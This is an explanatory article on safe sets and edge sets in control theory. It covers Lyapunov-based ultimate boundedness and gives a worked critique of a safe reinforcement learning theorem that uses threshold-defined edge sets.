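# Safe sets and edge sets: dividing a system's states by thresholds on a constraint function

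## What are the safe set and the edge set?

In control theory, a safe set is a collection of states in which a controlled system, such as a car, a robot arm or a chemical plant, counts as out of danger. One common way to draw such a set is to give every state a danger score and pick a threshold. States that score below the threshold form the safe set. States that score at or above it form a second set, which a small part of the literature calls the edge set. (Graph theory uses "edge set" for the links of a network, which is unrelated.)

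The term comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. Such a controller may do well in training without any guarantee that the system remains stable. In *Reinforcement learning control of constrained dynamic systems*, Han, Tian and colleagues (2021) set out to provide that guarantee. They divided the states in two so that they could prove that a learned controller always brings the system back from the dangerous part. The division already appears in a 2020 preprint of the paper. A master's thesis from an earlier stage of the project, *Model Free Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantee* (Tian, 2019), describes a self-driving car "perturbed to the edge of the zone of catastrophe" that should still recover in time, and the name may well come from that description.

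The score measures current danger, but the people near the machine mostly care about what happens next. So the main question about any such division is when a low score now means that the system can stay safe later.

### States, policies and trajectories

The state of a system is the list of numbers needed to predict how it will move, given the controller's later choices and apart from chance. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state consists of its distance to the wall in metres and its speed towards the wall in metres per second. Distance alone is not enough, because a parked car and a car moving at 15 m/s may both be 6 m from the wall but will move very differently over the next second.

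A controller, also called a policy, is a rule that picks an action at each moment based on the current state. For the car, the action is to brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². A policy may be fixed ("brake fully whenever the wall is closer than 20 m") or partly random, so *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines it as a map from states to probabilities over actions.

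A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from a starting state and a policy. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write one step of it as

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k),

where x_k is the state at step k, u_k the action, and w_k a disturbance such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice. Applying f again and again produces the whole trajectory. In reinforcement learning the designer usually does not know f and sees only the states that come out of it.

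### The constraint function and its threshold

A constraint function c gives each state a non-negative number that grows with danger. For the car, let

c = max(0, 10 − distance in metres).

The score is zero as long as the wall is at least 10 m away. Within 10 m, it rises by one for every metre the car advances, up to 10 at contact. Han and colleagues use functions of the same shape in their robot tasks, such as max(|x| − 2.4, 0), which is zero while the coordinate x lies between −2.4 and 2.4 and grows outside that range.

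A constraint function may also depend on the action, since flooring the accelerator near a wall is worse than braking there. Under a random policy π the score of a state is then an average over the actions that π might take:

c_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · c(s, a).

Suppose in some state braking scores 2 and accelerating scores 7. Then c_π for that state is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 under a policy that brakes 80% of the time, and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6 under one that brakes 20% of the time. The car's own constraint function doesn't depend on the action, so its c_π equals c under every policy.

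Now fix a threshold η (the Greek letter eta). Han and colleagues define two sets:

- the edge set Δ, all states with c_π(s) ≥ η, which they count as unsafe;
- the inner set B, all states with c_π(s) < η, whose members they call "absolutely safe".

Every state falls into exactly one of the two, and together they fill the state space S, so B ∪ Δ = S. Mathematicians would describe the inner set as a sublevel set of c_π. On a map, the land at or below 200 m is the sublevel set of the height function at 200 m, the land at or above it is the superlevel set, and the contour line runs between them. (Strictly, a sublevel set includes its contour line and the inner set leaves it out.)

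With η = 5, the car's inner set contains every state in which the wall is more than 5 m away, whatever the speed. The edge set contains the rest. A car that starts 12 m from the wall and rolls on at a steady 2 m/s crosses from one to the other like this:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | c | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | inner |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | inner |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | inner |
| 3.5 | 5 | 5 | edge |
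| 4 | 4 | 6 | edge |

The names "edge set" and "absolutely safe" can both mislead. In the car example, the edge set covers everything from the 5 m line to the wall, including the crash itself, rather than just a narrow boundary around the safe states. A state is called "absolutely safe" based only on its score, which doesn't account for speed here. A car 6 m from the wall scores 4 at both walking pace and motorway speed, but only the slow car can still stop in time.

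The division depends on the policy as well as the system. In the braking example above, the same state scores 3 under one policy and 6 under the other, so with η = 5, switching from the first policy to the second moves the state from the inner set to the edge set. The policy changes throughout training, so if c depends on the action, the border between the sets moves too.

### Three thresholds on one function

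Han and colleagues compare the same score with three different numbers, which are easy to confuse. Illustrative values for the car are b = 7 and d = 8.

| Threshold | Condition | Purpose | For the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | c_π(s) < η | separates the inner set from the edge set | η = 5: more than 5 m from the wall |
| b | c_π(s) ≤ b | marks out the starting set Γ, where trajectories begin | b = 7: at least 3 m from the wall |
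| d | expected c_π at every step ≤ d | states the safety limit of the control problem | d = 8: on a predictable run, never closer than 2 m |

The starting set overlaps both of the other sets when b is larger than η. Here it contains the whole inner set and the strip of the edge set between 3 m and 5 m from the wall. The overlap with the edge set makes recovery meaningful, because a controller that always started in the inner set would initially have nothing to recover from.

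If η were above d, a system could settle just below η and still break the safety limit. If b were above d, some permitted starting states would break the limit at step zero. So one would normally want η ≤ b ≤ d, though this ordering does not restrict how high the score climbs between the start and the inner set.

The limit d applies to an expected value, the average over all possible runs, so it can hold even when most runs exceed it. If the car touched the wall in four runs out of five (c = 10) and stood 10 m away in the fifth (c = 0), the average would be 8, which satisfies the limit d = 8. Kushwaha and Biron make the same point about expected costs in general. They distinguish limiting an expected cost from requiring the constraint to hold at every step of every run, and from requiring a whole run to stay safe with at least some stated probability.

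Schoellig and colleagues instead use d for a budget on the expected total cost over the entire run, the more usual formulation in reinforcement learning. Which kind of limit is stricter depends on the numbers, though Tian calls the stepwise limit far more restrictive than the usual discounted total. A limit of 8 at each of 100 steps allows a total of 800, so an undiscounted total budget of 8 is much stricter. A stepwise limit near zero, however, is stricter than a large total budget.

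### The same border in barrier notation

Much of control theory describes safe sets with the opposite sign. Instead of a danger score that should stay low, it uses a barrier function h that should stay at or above zero. Moving from one to the other takes one subtraction:

h = η − c.

For the car, h is 5 when the wall is 10 m away or more, 2 at a distance of 7 m, 0 at 5 m and −2 at 3 m. A low danger score has become a large safety reserve, and the condition c ≤ η has become h ≥ 0. Where c depends on the action, c_π takes the place of c. (The subtraction only changes the notation. To work as a barrier function in the full sense, h must also satisfy a condition on how fast it may fall.)

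The two descriptions differ on the contour line c = η. States there have h = 0, so the barrier convention puts them in the safe set, while Han and colleagues put them in the edge set. Their definition of boundedness requires c_π ≤ η eventually, so a system could satisfy it while staying in a state they count as unsafe. This matters little in practice, since a slightly lower threshold removes the inconsistency.

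Signs vary between authors too. Kushwaha and Biron take h ≤ 0 as safe and remark that h ≥ 0 is more common. Their example is a cart that must stay on a track while it balances a pole, with h = p² − p_max², where p is the cart's position and p_max the end of the track. Schoellig and colleagues use both directions in one article: a constraint g ≤ 0 for what the task demands, and a barrier b(x) ≥ 0 for the set that the controller keeps. (That b is a function and has no connection with the starting threshold b.)

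### Staying in a set and coming back to it

The definitions so far describe single states. Three further notions describe what trajectories do over time.

A set is forward invariant under a policy if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it forever. The car's inner set is not forward invariant under the policy of rolling at constant speed, because the car leaves it after 3.5 seconds, as the table of the approaching car shows.

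A set is controlled invariant if, from each of its states, some permitted choice of actions keeps the system inside the set. The definition requires a suitable policy to exist but does not specify which one. For example, the set of all parked positions is controlled invariant because a parked car can remain parked.

A system has uniform ultimate boundedness (UUB) if every trajectory from the starting set enters a given bounded region within a finite time and stays there. The classical version measures the system's error, meaning how far it is from where it should be. *Toward Reliable Designs of Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning Tracking Control for Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2021) requires that for every starting error of size at most a, there is a number of steps N after which the error stays at or below b. Han and colleagues replace the error with the score c_π, so a system that starts with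 c_π ≤ b must eventually reach c_π ≤ η and stay there. In their version, b is the starting bound rather than the final one.

UUB allows a system to leave the inner set temporarily, but forward invariance does not. Suppose the car starts 6 m from the wall, slides to 4 m, then reverses to 7 m and stays there. Its score rises from 4 to 6, then falls to 3. This run is compatible with UUB because the score ends below η = 5 for good, but it shows that the inner set is not forward invariant. The difference would matter if the wall were a cliff edge and the ground within 5 m of it were soft. Some methods aim for both properties. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on controllers that use an energy function, low on safe states, to keep the system inside the safe set and to bring it back from outside in finite time.

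### Three uses of "safe set"

Authors use the phrase "safe set" for at least three different things, and arguments that hold for one can fail for another.

Han and colleagues use the term "safe set" for the inner set. Their diagram labels the region below the threshold η "Safe set", and a state's membership depends only on its score and the threshold.

By "safe set", other authors mean the set of states that meet a stated constraint, such as "stay at least 2 m from the wall". Kushwaha and Biron draw such a safe set and then mark a smaller region inside it, the largest feasible set. In *SafeSpace*, Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) call the set that meets the constraint a "constraint set" and do not yet call it safe. It comes from the requirements of the problem and in general is not controlled invariant.

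In the third use, a safe set is one that the system can remain in. Ong and colleagues call a set safe only if it is controlled invariant and lies within the constraint set. The largest such set, also called the viability kernel, contains every state from which some control keeps the constraint satisfied forever. It is often hard to compute, so engineers tend to work with a smaller set that they have already proved safe. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) calls this smaller set the "known safe set". *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), which deals with systems under disturbance, notes that every safe set with a known control law is part of the largest one. A state outside the known safe set may therefore be safe even if nobody has proved it yet.

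Four states of the car separate the three uses. The threshold is η = 5 as before, and the stated constraint is to stay at least 2 m from the wall:

| State of the car | In the inner set? | Meets the constraint now? | Can meet it for ever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| parked, 20 m away | yes | yes | yes |
| 30 m/s, 6 m away | yes | yes | no |
| parked, 3 m away | no | yes | yes |
| parked, 1 m away | no | no | no |

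The middle two rows show that neither the inner set nor the largest safe set contains the other. Dividing states by score puts a car that is about to crash in the inner set and leaves out a stationary car that could safely stay where it is.

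## How do two level sets show that a system stays bounded?

The car's score doesn't depend on its speed, so a low score now does not guarantee a low score later. Control theorists have long avoided this problem by instead using a function that they can prove decreases over time.

The idea goes back to the Russian mathematician Alexander Lyapunov, who published *The General Problem of Stability of Motion* in 1892. His method, as Mahindrakar (2025), in *Nonlinear Systems Analysis*, describes it, uses an energy-like function V of the state. V is zero at the state where the system should rest and positive everywhere else. A pendulum with friction, for example, keeps losing energy until it hangs still. If the state x changes at the rate ẋ = f(t, x), then V changes along a trajectory at the rate

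V̇ = ∂V/∂x · f(t, x).

We can compute V̇ from the equation of motion without solving it. If V̇ is never positive, a trajectory that starts with V ≤ C keeps V ≤ C at all later times, so the sublevel set V ≤ C is forward invariant. Blanchini and Miani (2008) base much of *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* on this property.

### Settling near the target

Wind, noise and modelling errors usually keep a real system from coming fully to rest. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, gives a small example,

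ẋ = −x + δ sin t,

in which x decays towards zero while a periodic push of strength δ disturbs it. Let δ = 1 and let x start at 5. The push never exceeds 1 in size, so the solution satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ 1 + 4e^(−t).

It follows that |x| never exceeds 5 and that it stays at or below 2 from about 1.4 seconds on. A tighter bound takes longer: 3.7 seconds for 1.1, and 6 seconds for 1.01. (The true oscillation settles at an amplitude of about 0.7. The estimate is looser because it covers every push of size at most 1, including a constant one, which would hold x near 1.)

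The number 2 here is an ultimate bound. In continuous time, the solutions of ẋ = f(t, x) have UUB with ultimate bound r if, for every starting distance a below some fixed limit, there is a waiting time T such that

‖x(t₀)‖ ≤ a implies ‖x(t)‖ ≤ r for all t ≥ t₀ + T.

Here ‖x‖ is the distance from the rest state and t₀ is the starting time. "Uniform" means that T may depend on a and r but not on t₀, so the same waiting time is long enough for any t₀.

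### The band between two level sets

For most nonlinear systems nobody can write down the solution, so the proof has to work from V alone. Pick two levels, ε and a larger value C, and consider the band of states with ε ≤ V ≤ C. Suppose V falls everywhere in the band, though not necessarily below it. The lecture slides *Nonlinear Control Lecture # 10 Time Varying and Perturbed Systems* derive the time of passage as follows:

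1. At each state in the band, V falls at least as fast as some continuous, positive function W. If the band is closed and bounded, W has a smallest value k on it, and k is greater than zero.
2. While a trajectory is in the band, V(x(t)) ≤ C − k(t − t₀).
3. The trajectory therefore reaches V ≤ ε within a time of (C − ε)/k.

Once a trajectory enters the set where V ≤ ε, it cannot leave. Skjetne (2004), in *Set-stability for nonlinear systems*, proves this by contradiction. If the trajectory did leave, there would be a first moment at which V reached some value slightly above ε. The state at that moment would lie in the band, where V is falling, so V would have been higher an instant earlier. V would therefore have passed that value before the first moment it reached it, which is impossible. The same reasoning shows that a trajectory cannot cross C.

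Below ε, V may rise and fall freely, so the argument still holds under disturbances. A constant disturbance matters most near the rest state, where the pull back toward it is weakest.

In Schuster's example, V = x²/2 gives V̇ ≤ −x² + |x|, which is negative whenever |x| > 1. The levels C = 12.5 and ε = 2 correspond to |x| = 5 and |x| = 2. Between these levels, the slowest guaranteed rate of decrease is 2 per second, at |x| = 2, so V takes at most 10.5/2 = 5.25 seconds to fall from C to ε. The explicit solution gave 1.4 seconds; this estimate is cruder because it applies the slowest rate to the whole band.

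The edge set developed from this band. Han and colleagues apply the scheme to learned controllers, replacing C with the starting threshold b and ε with the threshold η. In the classical argument, one first finds a function that decreases and then sets the levels. But a designer chooses a danger score because it measures danger, and still has to show that the system reduces it. The car's score, for example, rises whenever the car approaches within 10 m of the wall.

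### From level sets to distances

An engineer usually wants the answer as a distance. The conversion uses two comparison functions, α₁ and α₂, which are continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero, and which enclose V from below and above:

α₁(‖x‖) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(‖x‖).

Now suppose V̇ ≤ −W(x) at every state at least μ away from the rest state, with W continuous and positive there. Choose C greater than α₂(μ), with the set V ≤ C closed, bounded and inside the region where these conditions hold. The theorem then guarantees that every trajectory starting in V ≤ C stays in it and satisfies

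‖x(t)‖ ≤ max{ β(‖x(t₀)‖, t − t₀), α₁⁻¹(α₂(μ)) },

where β shrinks to zero as time passes. What remains is the ultimate bound α₁⁻¹(α₂(μ)).

Within distance μ, V can be as high as α₂(μ), so the inner level set must go up to ε = α₂(μ) to guarantee that it contains the whole ball of radius μ. A state with V ≤ ε can lie as far out as α₁⁻¹(ε), which gives the bound. This bound does not depend on where the trajectory started, and it shrinks to zero as μ does.

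Suppose V = x₁² + 4x₂² falls everywhere outside the unit circle, so that μ = 1. On the circle, V ranges from 1 at (1, 0) to 4 at (0, 1), so the smallest sublevel set that contains the circle is V ≤ 4. This set is an ellipse that extends 1 from the origin along the x₂ axis and 2 along the x₁ axis, so the ultimate bound is 2, which is larger than μ. With α₁(r) = r² and α₂(r) = 4r², the formula gives the same bound, since α₂(1) = 4 and α₁⁻¹(4) = 2.

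The larger number is necessary because a trajectory could move away from the rest state even while V falls. For example, it could leave the circle at (0.2, 0.98), where V is about 3.88, and reach (1.9, 0), where V is 3.61. V would fall the whole way while the distance from the rest state nearly doubled.

If a trajectory starts in V ≤ 16 and V falls by at least 2 per second while it is between 16 and 4, the trajectory reaches V ≤ 4 within (16 − 4)/2 = 6 seconds.

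The bound depends on the choice of V as well as on the system. If x₁² + x₂² also fell everywhere outside the circle, its round level sets would give a bound of 1. Stretched level sets give a looser bound, as a worked example in *Nonlinear Control Lecture # 10 Time Varying and Perturbed Systems* shows. The system behaves like a damped spring that weakens as it stretches, under a disturbance of size at most d. V falls once the distance from rest exceeds 3.24d, but the ultimate bound is 5.98d. The proof works only for d below about 0.228, because with a larger disturbance the inner level set no longer fits inside the outer one.

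### Staying, approaching and arriving

The band argument establishes three properties together, and in other settings they can come apart.

Forward invariance requires only that trajectories already in the set stay there. Blanchini and Miani give the example of a positive system, in which quantities that start non-negative stay non-negative. The set of non-negative states is therefore invariant, even if the quantities grow without limit.

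A set attracts trajectories if their distance to it shrinks to zero, even if they never reach it. For example, under ẋ = −x, the trajectory from x = 1 is e^(−t), which approaches zero but never gets there. In the band argument, the positive minimum rate k guarantees that trajectories reach the set. Schuster notes that a rest state can attract all nearby trajectories and still be unstable, because some of them first travel far away.

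Ultimate boundedness allows a trajectory to leave the bounding set before it finally settles there. In the ellipse example, the disc of radius 2 contains the point (0, 2), where V is 16. A trajectory starting there may move out to a distance of almost 4 before it settles within 2. The disc is therefore an ultimate bound but not invariant, while the ellipse V ≤ 4 inside it is both. Athanasopoulos, Bitsoris and Vassilaki, in *Ultimate boundedness and robust stabilization of bilinear discrete-time systems*, define the two properties separately and note that if a set is known to be invariant, a trajectory needs to enter it only once to remain there.

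### Why discrete time needs more

Digital controllers act in steps, and so do the learned controllers of Han and colleagues. Stepwise motion breaks the part of the argument that keeps a trajectory from leaving. Let a single number s change by the rule

- s becomes 0.5s when |s| ≥ 1;
- s becomes −3s when |s| < 1.

Call |s| < 1 the inner set and |s| ≥ 1 the edge set. Starting from 8, the state runs through

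8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, −1.5, −0.75, 2.25, 1.125, 0.56, −1.69, −0.84, 2.53, …

The state's size halves at every step taken from the edge set, as the band argument requires. Yet the state repeatedly leaves the inner set unless it starts at zero.

In continuous time, a trajectory leaving V ≤ ε would have to pass through the states just above ε, where V is falling, so it cannot leave. A discrete step can skip those states by going directly from a state inside the set, where no condition applies, to one outside it. This can happen even without the break in the rule at |s| = 1, because a continuous rule that takes 1 to 0.5 can still take 0.5 to −1.5.

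A proof in discrete time therefore also has to limit how far one step from the inner set can raise the function. Athanasopoulos and colleagues do this with a comparison function h that never decreases. In the simplest version, v is a single function of the state, and two conditions hold:

- the next value of v is at most h(v);
- h(z) ≤ qz for some q < 1 and every z between an inner level z₁ and an outer level z₂.

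Because h never decreases, a state with v ≤ z₁ has a next value of v of at most h(z₁) ≤ qz₁, so it cannot jump out of the set where v ≤ z₁. A trajectory that starts with v ≤ z₂ enters this set within N steps, where N is the smallest whole number with q^N ≤ z₁/z₂.

For the jumping state, with v = |s|, the test fails at level 1. States just below 1 jump to almost 3, so h must be at least 3 from 1 onward, and h(1) cannot be below 1. The test does succeed with z₁ = 4 and q = 0.75. (Athanasopoulos and colleagues assume a continuous rule, but this step doesn't need one.) The system is therefore ultimately bounded, and direct calculation shows that |s| eventually stays below 3. Although v decreases in the edge set, the system can still leave the set |s| < 1.

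The guaranteed number of steps can be large. Athanasopoulos and colleagues apply their method to a system with two state variables and an unknown but bounded disturbance. The outer set is five times the size of the inner one, and the best factor they find is q = 0.99, so the formula gives 161 steps.

### From known to uncertain systems

In the 1960s, books by Joseph LaSalle and Solomon Lefschetz and by Taro Yoshizawa extended Lyapunov's method from convergence to boundedness. Control engineers then applied the extended method to machines whose parameters they knew only within limits. In *Continuous state feedback guaranteeing uniform ultimate boundedness for uncertain dynamic systems*, Corless and Leitmann (1981) assumed that only the set of possible values of the uncertain elements is known, and constructed continuous controllers that bring every response into an arbitrarily small neighbourhood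 of the zero state. In *Linear ultimate boundedness control of uncertain dynamical systems*, Barmish, Petersen and Feuer sought the same result with linear controllers, and remarked that ultimate boundedness in a small neighbourhood amounts to "practical" asymptotic stability.

These methods typically start from a function and use whatever level sets it has. In *Ultimate boundedness control for uncertain discrete-time systems via set-induced Lyapunov functions*, Blanchini (1994) started instead from a given bounded set and a required speed of convergence. For linear discrete-time systems with uncertain parameters and inputs, he showed that a controller meeting these requirements exists if and only if a certain Lyapunov function exists. He did not fix the form of that function in advance. Lin and Antsaklis, in *Synthesis of Uniformly Ultimate Boundedness Switching Laws*, later applied the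 approach to systems that switch between several modes.

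## What does the theorem on the edge set prove?

The classical band argument needs an equation of motion to check that V falls, but designers of learned controllers usually don't have one. Tian first gives a result that requires a function L to fall at every state, then drops it as impractical because it imposes one condition per state. The replacement requires L to fall only on average over the visited states.

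*Reinforcement Learning Control of Constrained Dynamic Systems* applies this averaged condition to the edge set alone, so the controller must reduce danger only where the score is high and can otherwise pursue its task. The conditions below come from the 2020 preprint. The 2021 journal version in *Automatica* has the same abstract but may word the theorem differently.

### The definition and the two conditions

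Definition 2 puts the score-based version of UUB into symbols. A system under policy π has UUB with ultimate bound η if there are a starting bound b and a waiting time T, the same for every starting time t₀, such that

c_π(s_{t₀}) ≤ b implies c_π(s_t) ≤ η for all t ≥ t₀ + T.

Tian's earlier version limits the expected score instead of the score itself. The theorem limits both, because under its conditions the edge set has probability zero from some step on.

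Theorem 1 needs a few more symbols:

- ρ is the distribution from which the starting state comes. All its states score at most b.
- s′ is the state that follows s under policy π.
- 1_Δ(s) equals 1 if s is in the edge set Δ and 0 otherwise.
- N is the last step at which the system has a positive probability of being in the edge set.
- μ_N is the average distribution of the state over the steps from 0 to N. To draw from it, pick one of these steps at random and take the state at that step.
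- L is a non-negative function of the state, in the role that V played in the classical argument.

The theorem assumes that positive constants α₁, α₂ and α₃ exist such that

(2) α₁ c_π(s) ≤ L(s) ≤ α₂ c_π(s),

(3) E[L(s′) 1_Δ(s′) − L(s) 1_Δ(s)] < −α₃ E[c_π(s) 1_Δ(s)], with s drawn from μ_N.

Under (2), L is small where the score is small and large where the score is large. Condition (3) is the averaged decrease. The indicator 1_Δ replaces L by zero in the inner set, so each step of a trajectory contributes to (3) in one of four ways:

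| Step | Adds to the left side | Adds to the right side |
|---|---|---|
| inner to inner | 0 | 0 |
| edge to edge | L(s′) − L(s) | −α₃ c_π(s) |
| edge to inner | −L(s) | −α₃ c_π(s) |
| inner to edge | L(s′) | 0 |

A return to the edge set makes the inequality harder for the controller to satisfy, because it adds the full value of L to the side that must be negative.

The theorem proves that the system has UUB with ultimate bound η and that its expected score never exceeds α₂b/α₃ + η. If the safety limit d is at least that sum, the controller respects the limit at every step.

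### How the proof works

Let e_t be the expected edge cost at step t, meaning the expected value of c_π(s_t) 1_Δ(s_t). Let ℓ_t be the expected edge value of L, with L in place of c_π. Multiplying (3) by the number of steps turns its averages into sums:

(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + … + (ℓ_{N+1} − ℓ_N) < −α₃(e₀ + e₁ + … + e_N).

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose N were infinite. Over the first M steps, the left side of (3) averages (ℓ_M − ℓ₀)/M. Since ℓ_M is never negative and ℓ₀ is fixed, the limit for large M cannot be negative. The right side cannot be positive. Condition (3) would then place a number that is at least zero strictly below a number that is at most zero, which is impossible. So N is finite.
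2. After step N the edge set has probability zero, so the score stays below η. This is UUB.
3. In the sum, every ℓ from ℓ₁ to ℓ_N appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and ℓ_{N+1} is zero. What remains is e₀ + e₁ + … + e_N < ℓ₀/α₃.
4. Starting states score at most b, so ℓ₀ is at most α₂b. No single e_t can exceed the total, and the inner set adds at most η to the expected score. The expected score at any step is therefore below α₂b/α₃ + η.

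The consequences below are derived from conditions (2) and (3) and are not claims by Han and colleagues.

When N is finite, (3) reduces to the inequality in item 3, which limits the expected total edge cost over the whole run, regardless of the order in which the costs occur. This is easy to satisfy. If L = c_π, then (3) holds for any policy with a finite N, a finite total edge cost and some chance of starting in the edge set, as long as α₃ is small enough.

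This makes the theorem's first conclusion nearly circular. A finite N means that the system leaves the edge set for good by a fixed step, which is what UUB requires. Condition (3) can hold only if N is finite, and if N is finite, the condition holds for some α₃ in all but a few special cases. In the classical theorem, the engineer learns where trajectories will end up by checking the direction of V at each state, but condition (3) already includes that information through N.

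The special cases include the best-behaved systems. If every run starts in the inner set, then ℓ₀ = 0, and item 3 would require a total edge cost below zero. A car that starts parked 20 m from the wall and stays there never enters the edge set, so N does not exist for it. Such a system has UUB trivially, but the theorem does not cover it.

### A state that halves

Let the state be a single number that starts at 8 and halves at every step. Take η = 1 and L = c = |s|, so that α₁ = α₂ = 1. The state runs through

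8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, …

and the first four values are in the edge set, since a score equal to η counts as edge. So N = 3. The left side of the summed condition is

(4 − 8) + (2 − 4) + (1 − 2) + (0 − 1) = −8,

where the last bracket contains 0 instead of 0.5 because the indicator removes inner states. The edge costs add up to 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15. Condition (3) becomes −8 < −15α₃, so α₃ must be below 8/15, or about 0.533.

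With α₃ = 0.5 and b = 8, the ceiling is 8/0.5 + 1 = 17. The true peak is 8, at the start. Raising α₃ towards 8/15 lowers the ceiling towards 16, but not below it.

No choice of L can lower the ceiling to K + η, where K is the expected total edge cost. Condition (3) requires α₃ to be less than ℓ₀/K, and ℓ₀ is at most α₂b, so α₂b/α₃ is always greater than K. In the classical theorem, the tightness of the bound depended on the shape of V, as the ellipse and the circle showed. Here the best available bound depends only on the total edge cost, not on L.

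The total is a poor guide to the peak. The following four runs all start at 8, with η = 1 and L = c:

| Run of scores | Total edge cost K | α₃ must be below | Ceiling is above | True peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1, then below 1 | 15 | 0.533 | 16 | 8 |
| 8, 12, then below 1 | 20 | 0.4 | 21 | 12 |
| 8, 0.5, 4, then below 1 | 12 | 0.667 | 13 | 8 |
| 8, then 1 for a hundred steps, then below 1 | 108 | 0.074 | 109 | 8 |

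The run that lingers exactly at the threshold gets by far the highest ceiling, although it never rises above its starting score, while the run that climbs to 12 gets a much lower one. In that second run, L rises by half in the middle of the edge set and (3) still holds, which shows how far the averaged condition departs from the classical one.

Tian remarks that the magnitude of α₃ doesn't affect the stability guarantee. This is right for the final bound η, because any positive α₃ rules out an infinite N. But the ceiling before that bound applies does depend on the magnitude of α₃. In the halving example, α₃ = 0.01 easily satisfies the condition and gives a ceiling of 801.

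### Why the safety limit must exceed b + η

The constant α₃ is always smaller than α₂. The edge cost at step zero, e₀, is part of the total edge cost, so

α₃e₀ ≤ α₃(e₀ + … + e_N) < ℓ₀ ≤ α₂e₀,

and dividing by e₀ gives α₃ < α₂. (If e₀ were zero, ℓ₀ would be zero too and (3) would fail.) Tian states the special case L = c, for which α₃ must be below 1 because larger values make the problem infeasible.

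It follows that α₂b/α₃ is greater than b, and the ceiling is greater than b + η. A designer who wants to use the theorem to confirm the safety limit must set d above b + η. Some starting states must also lie in the edge set, so b is at least η, and d must be greater than 2η.

The thresholds used for the car so far were η = 5, b = 7 and d = 8. They satisfy the natural ordering η ≤ b ≤ d, but the theorem requires d above 12. The car touches the wall at a score of 10, so for this car the theorem cannot confirm any limit low enough to rule out a collision.

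With lower thresholds, the theorem can prove that the limit holds. Let η = 2 and b = 3, with d still 8. If L = c and α₃ is at least 0.5, the ceiling 3/α₃ + 2 is at most 8, and (3) requires a total edge cost below 6. Suppose the car starts at rest 7 m from the wall, where it scores 3, and backs away at its full 5 m/s². If the controller takes one step per second, the car has moved 2.5 m by the next step and scores 0.5. The total edge cost is 3, which is below 6, so the theorem proves that the limit holds.

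If the controller takes ten steps per second, the car moves in exactly the same way, but it is in the edge set at the start and at every step up to 0.6 s. Its scores at these times are 3, 2.975, 2.9, 2.775, 2.6, 2.375 and 2.1, which add up to about 18.7. The ceiling rises above 20.7, so the theorem no longer proves a limit of 8, even though the car never scores more than 3 and retreats as fast as it can.

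The total grows with the number of steps, but the limit d applies to each step separately. A controller that reacts more often is usually safer, yet the theorem gives it a worse guarantee. Multiplying each edge cost by the length of the step would keep the total steady, but the proof would then fail at item 4, because a single score could be ten times larger than its contribution to the total.

### Leaving the inner set before step N

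The theorem does not prove that the inner set is forward invariant before step N. In the third run of the table, which satisfies (3) with α₃ = 0.5, the state enters the inner set at step 1 and leaves it at step 2.

A run that starts inside the inner set can reach even worse scores. Suppose half of all runs start at 8 and halve as before, while the other half start at 0.9, jump to 20 and then return to the inner set for good. The expected edge value at the start is 4, since the runs from 0.9 contribute nothing to it. The expected total edge cost is (15 + 20)/2 = 17.5, so condition (3) holds for every α₃ below 4/17.5, or about 0.229. The theorem therefore applies, even though a state that counts as "absolutely safe" leads in one step to a score of 20.

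The runs that start at 8 make this possible because they leave slack in (3) that the runs from 0.9 use up. The runs from 0.9 would violate (3) on their own, because nothing would offset their visit to the edge set. A designer who wants a guarantee for starts in the inner set has to examine those starts separately, and the theorem does not help with them.

An earlier version of the theorem, in Tian's thesis, makes the stronger claim that a trajectory from the inner safe set never leaves the safe set. The thesis, which credits the theorem and its proof to Han, defines the safe set by c_π < d and the inner safe set by c_π ≤ α₁d/α₂. This version requires a decrease along stretches of trajectory from the edge set and has no term for jumps from the inner set to the edge set.

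The jumping state, which halves when |s| ≥ 1 and moves to −3s otherwise, is a counterexample. Let L = c = |s|, η = 1 and d = 1.5. The score halves from every edge state, so the decrease condition holds with α₃ = 0.5. But a trajectory that starts at 0.9, well within the inner safe set, moves to −2.7 in one step. The proof fails because it applies the decrease to trajectories from the inner safe set, but the condition requires no decrease in the part of that set below η.

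The 2020 theorem does not include this claim, and its indicator gives the correct result for the jumping state. That state keeps returning to the edge set, so N is infinite and (3) cannot hold.

### An average over runs

The ceiling applies to the expected score, so individual runs can exceed it. Suppose, with η = 1 and L = c as before, that the state starts at 8, moves to 0.5 in 99 runs out of 100 and to 500 in the other, and then stays below 1 in every run. The expected total edge cost is 8 + 0.01 × 500 = 13, so α₃ = 0.5 satisfies (3) and the ceiling is again 17. The expected score at step 1 is about 5.5, well under the ceiling, but one run in a hundred reaches 500.

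The limit on the total edge cost does give some protection to individual runs. If a run ever reaches a score of M, with M at least η, its own total edge cost is at least M. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, the chance of this happening is below

α₂b/(α₃M).

In the example, the theorem puts the chance of ever reaching 500 below 16/500, or 3.2%, while the true chance is 1%. A similar argument limits the time spent in danger. The constraint function is at least η at each step in the edge set, so the expected number of such steps is below α₂b/(α₃η). For the halving state with α₃ = 0.5, the bound is 16 steps and the true number is 4.

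These two limits seem to be the most useful part of the theorem because they hold over the whole run, not only at one step. But they are loose at ordinary danger levels. For the car with η = 2, b = 3 and α₃ = 0.5, the theorem shows only that the chance of ever touching the wall, where c = 10, is below 60%.

The average in (3) is also taken over starting states. Definition 2 covers every start with a score of at most b, but (3) covers only the starts that ρ produces. If every run starts at 8, the condition gives no information about a start at 7 unless a run from 8 passes through that same state. Nor does it give any information about a state that the system reaches only through an unexpected push, if no run from ρ would reach it. The theorem covers the whole starting set only if ρ does, and even then many well-behaved starts can offset a few badly behaved ones in the average until step N.

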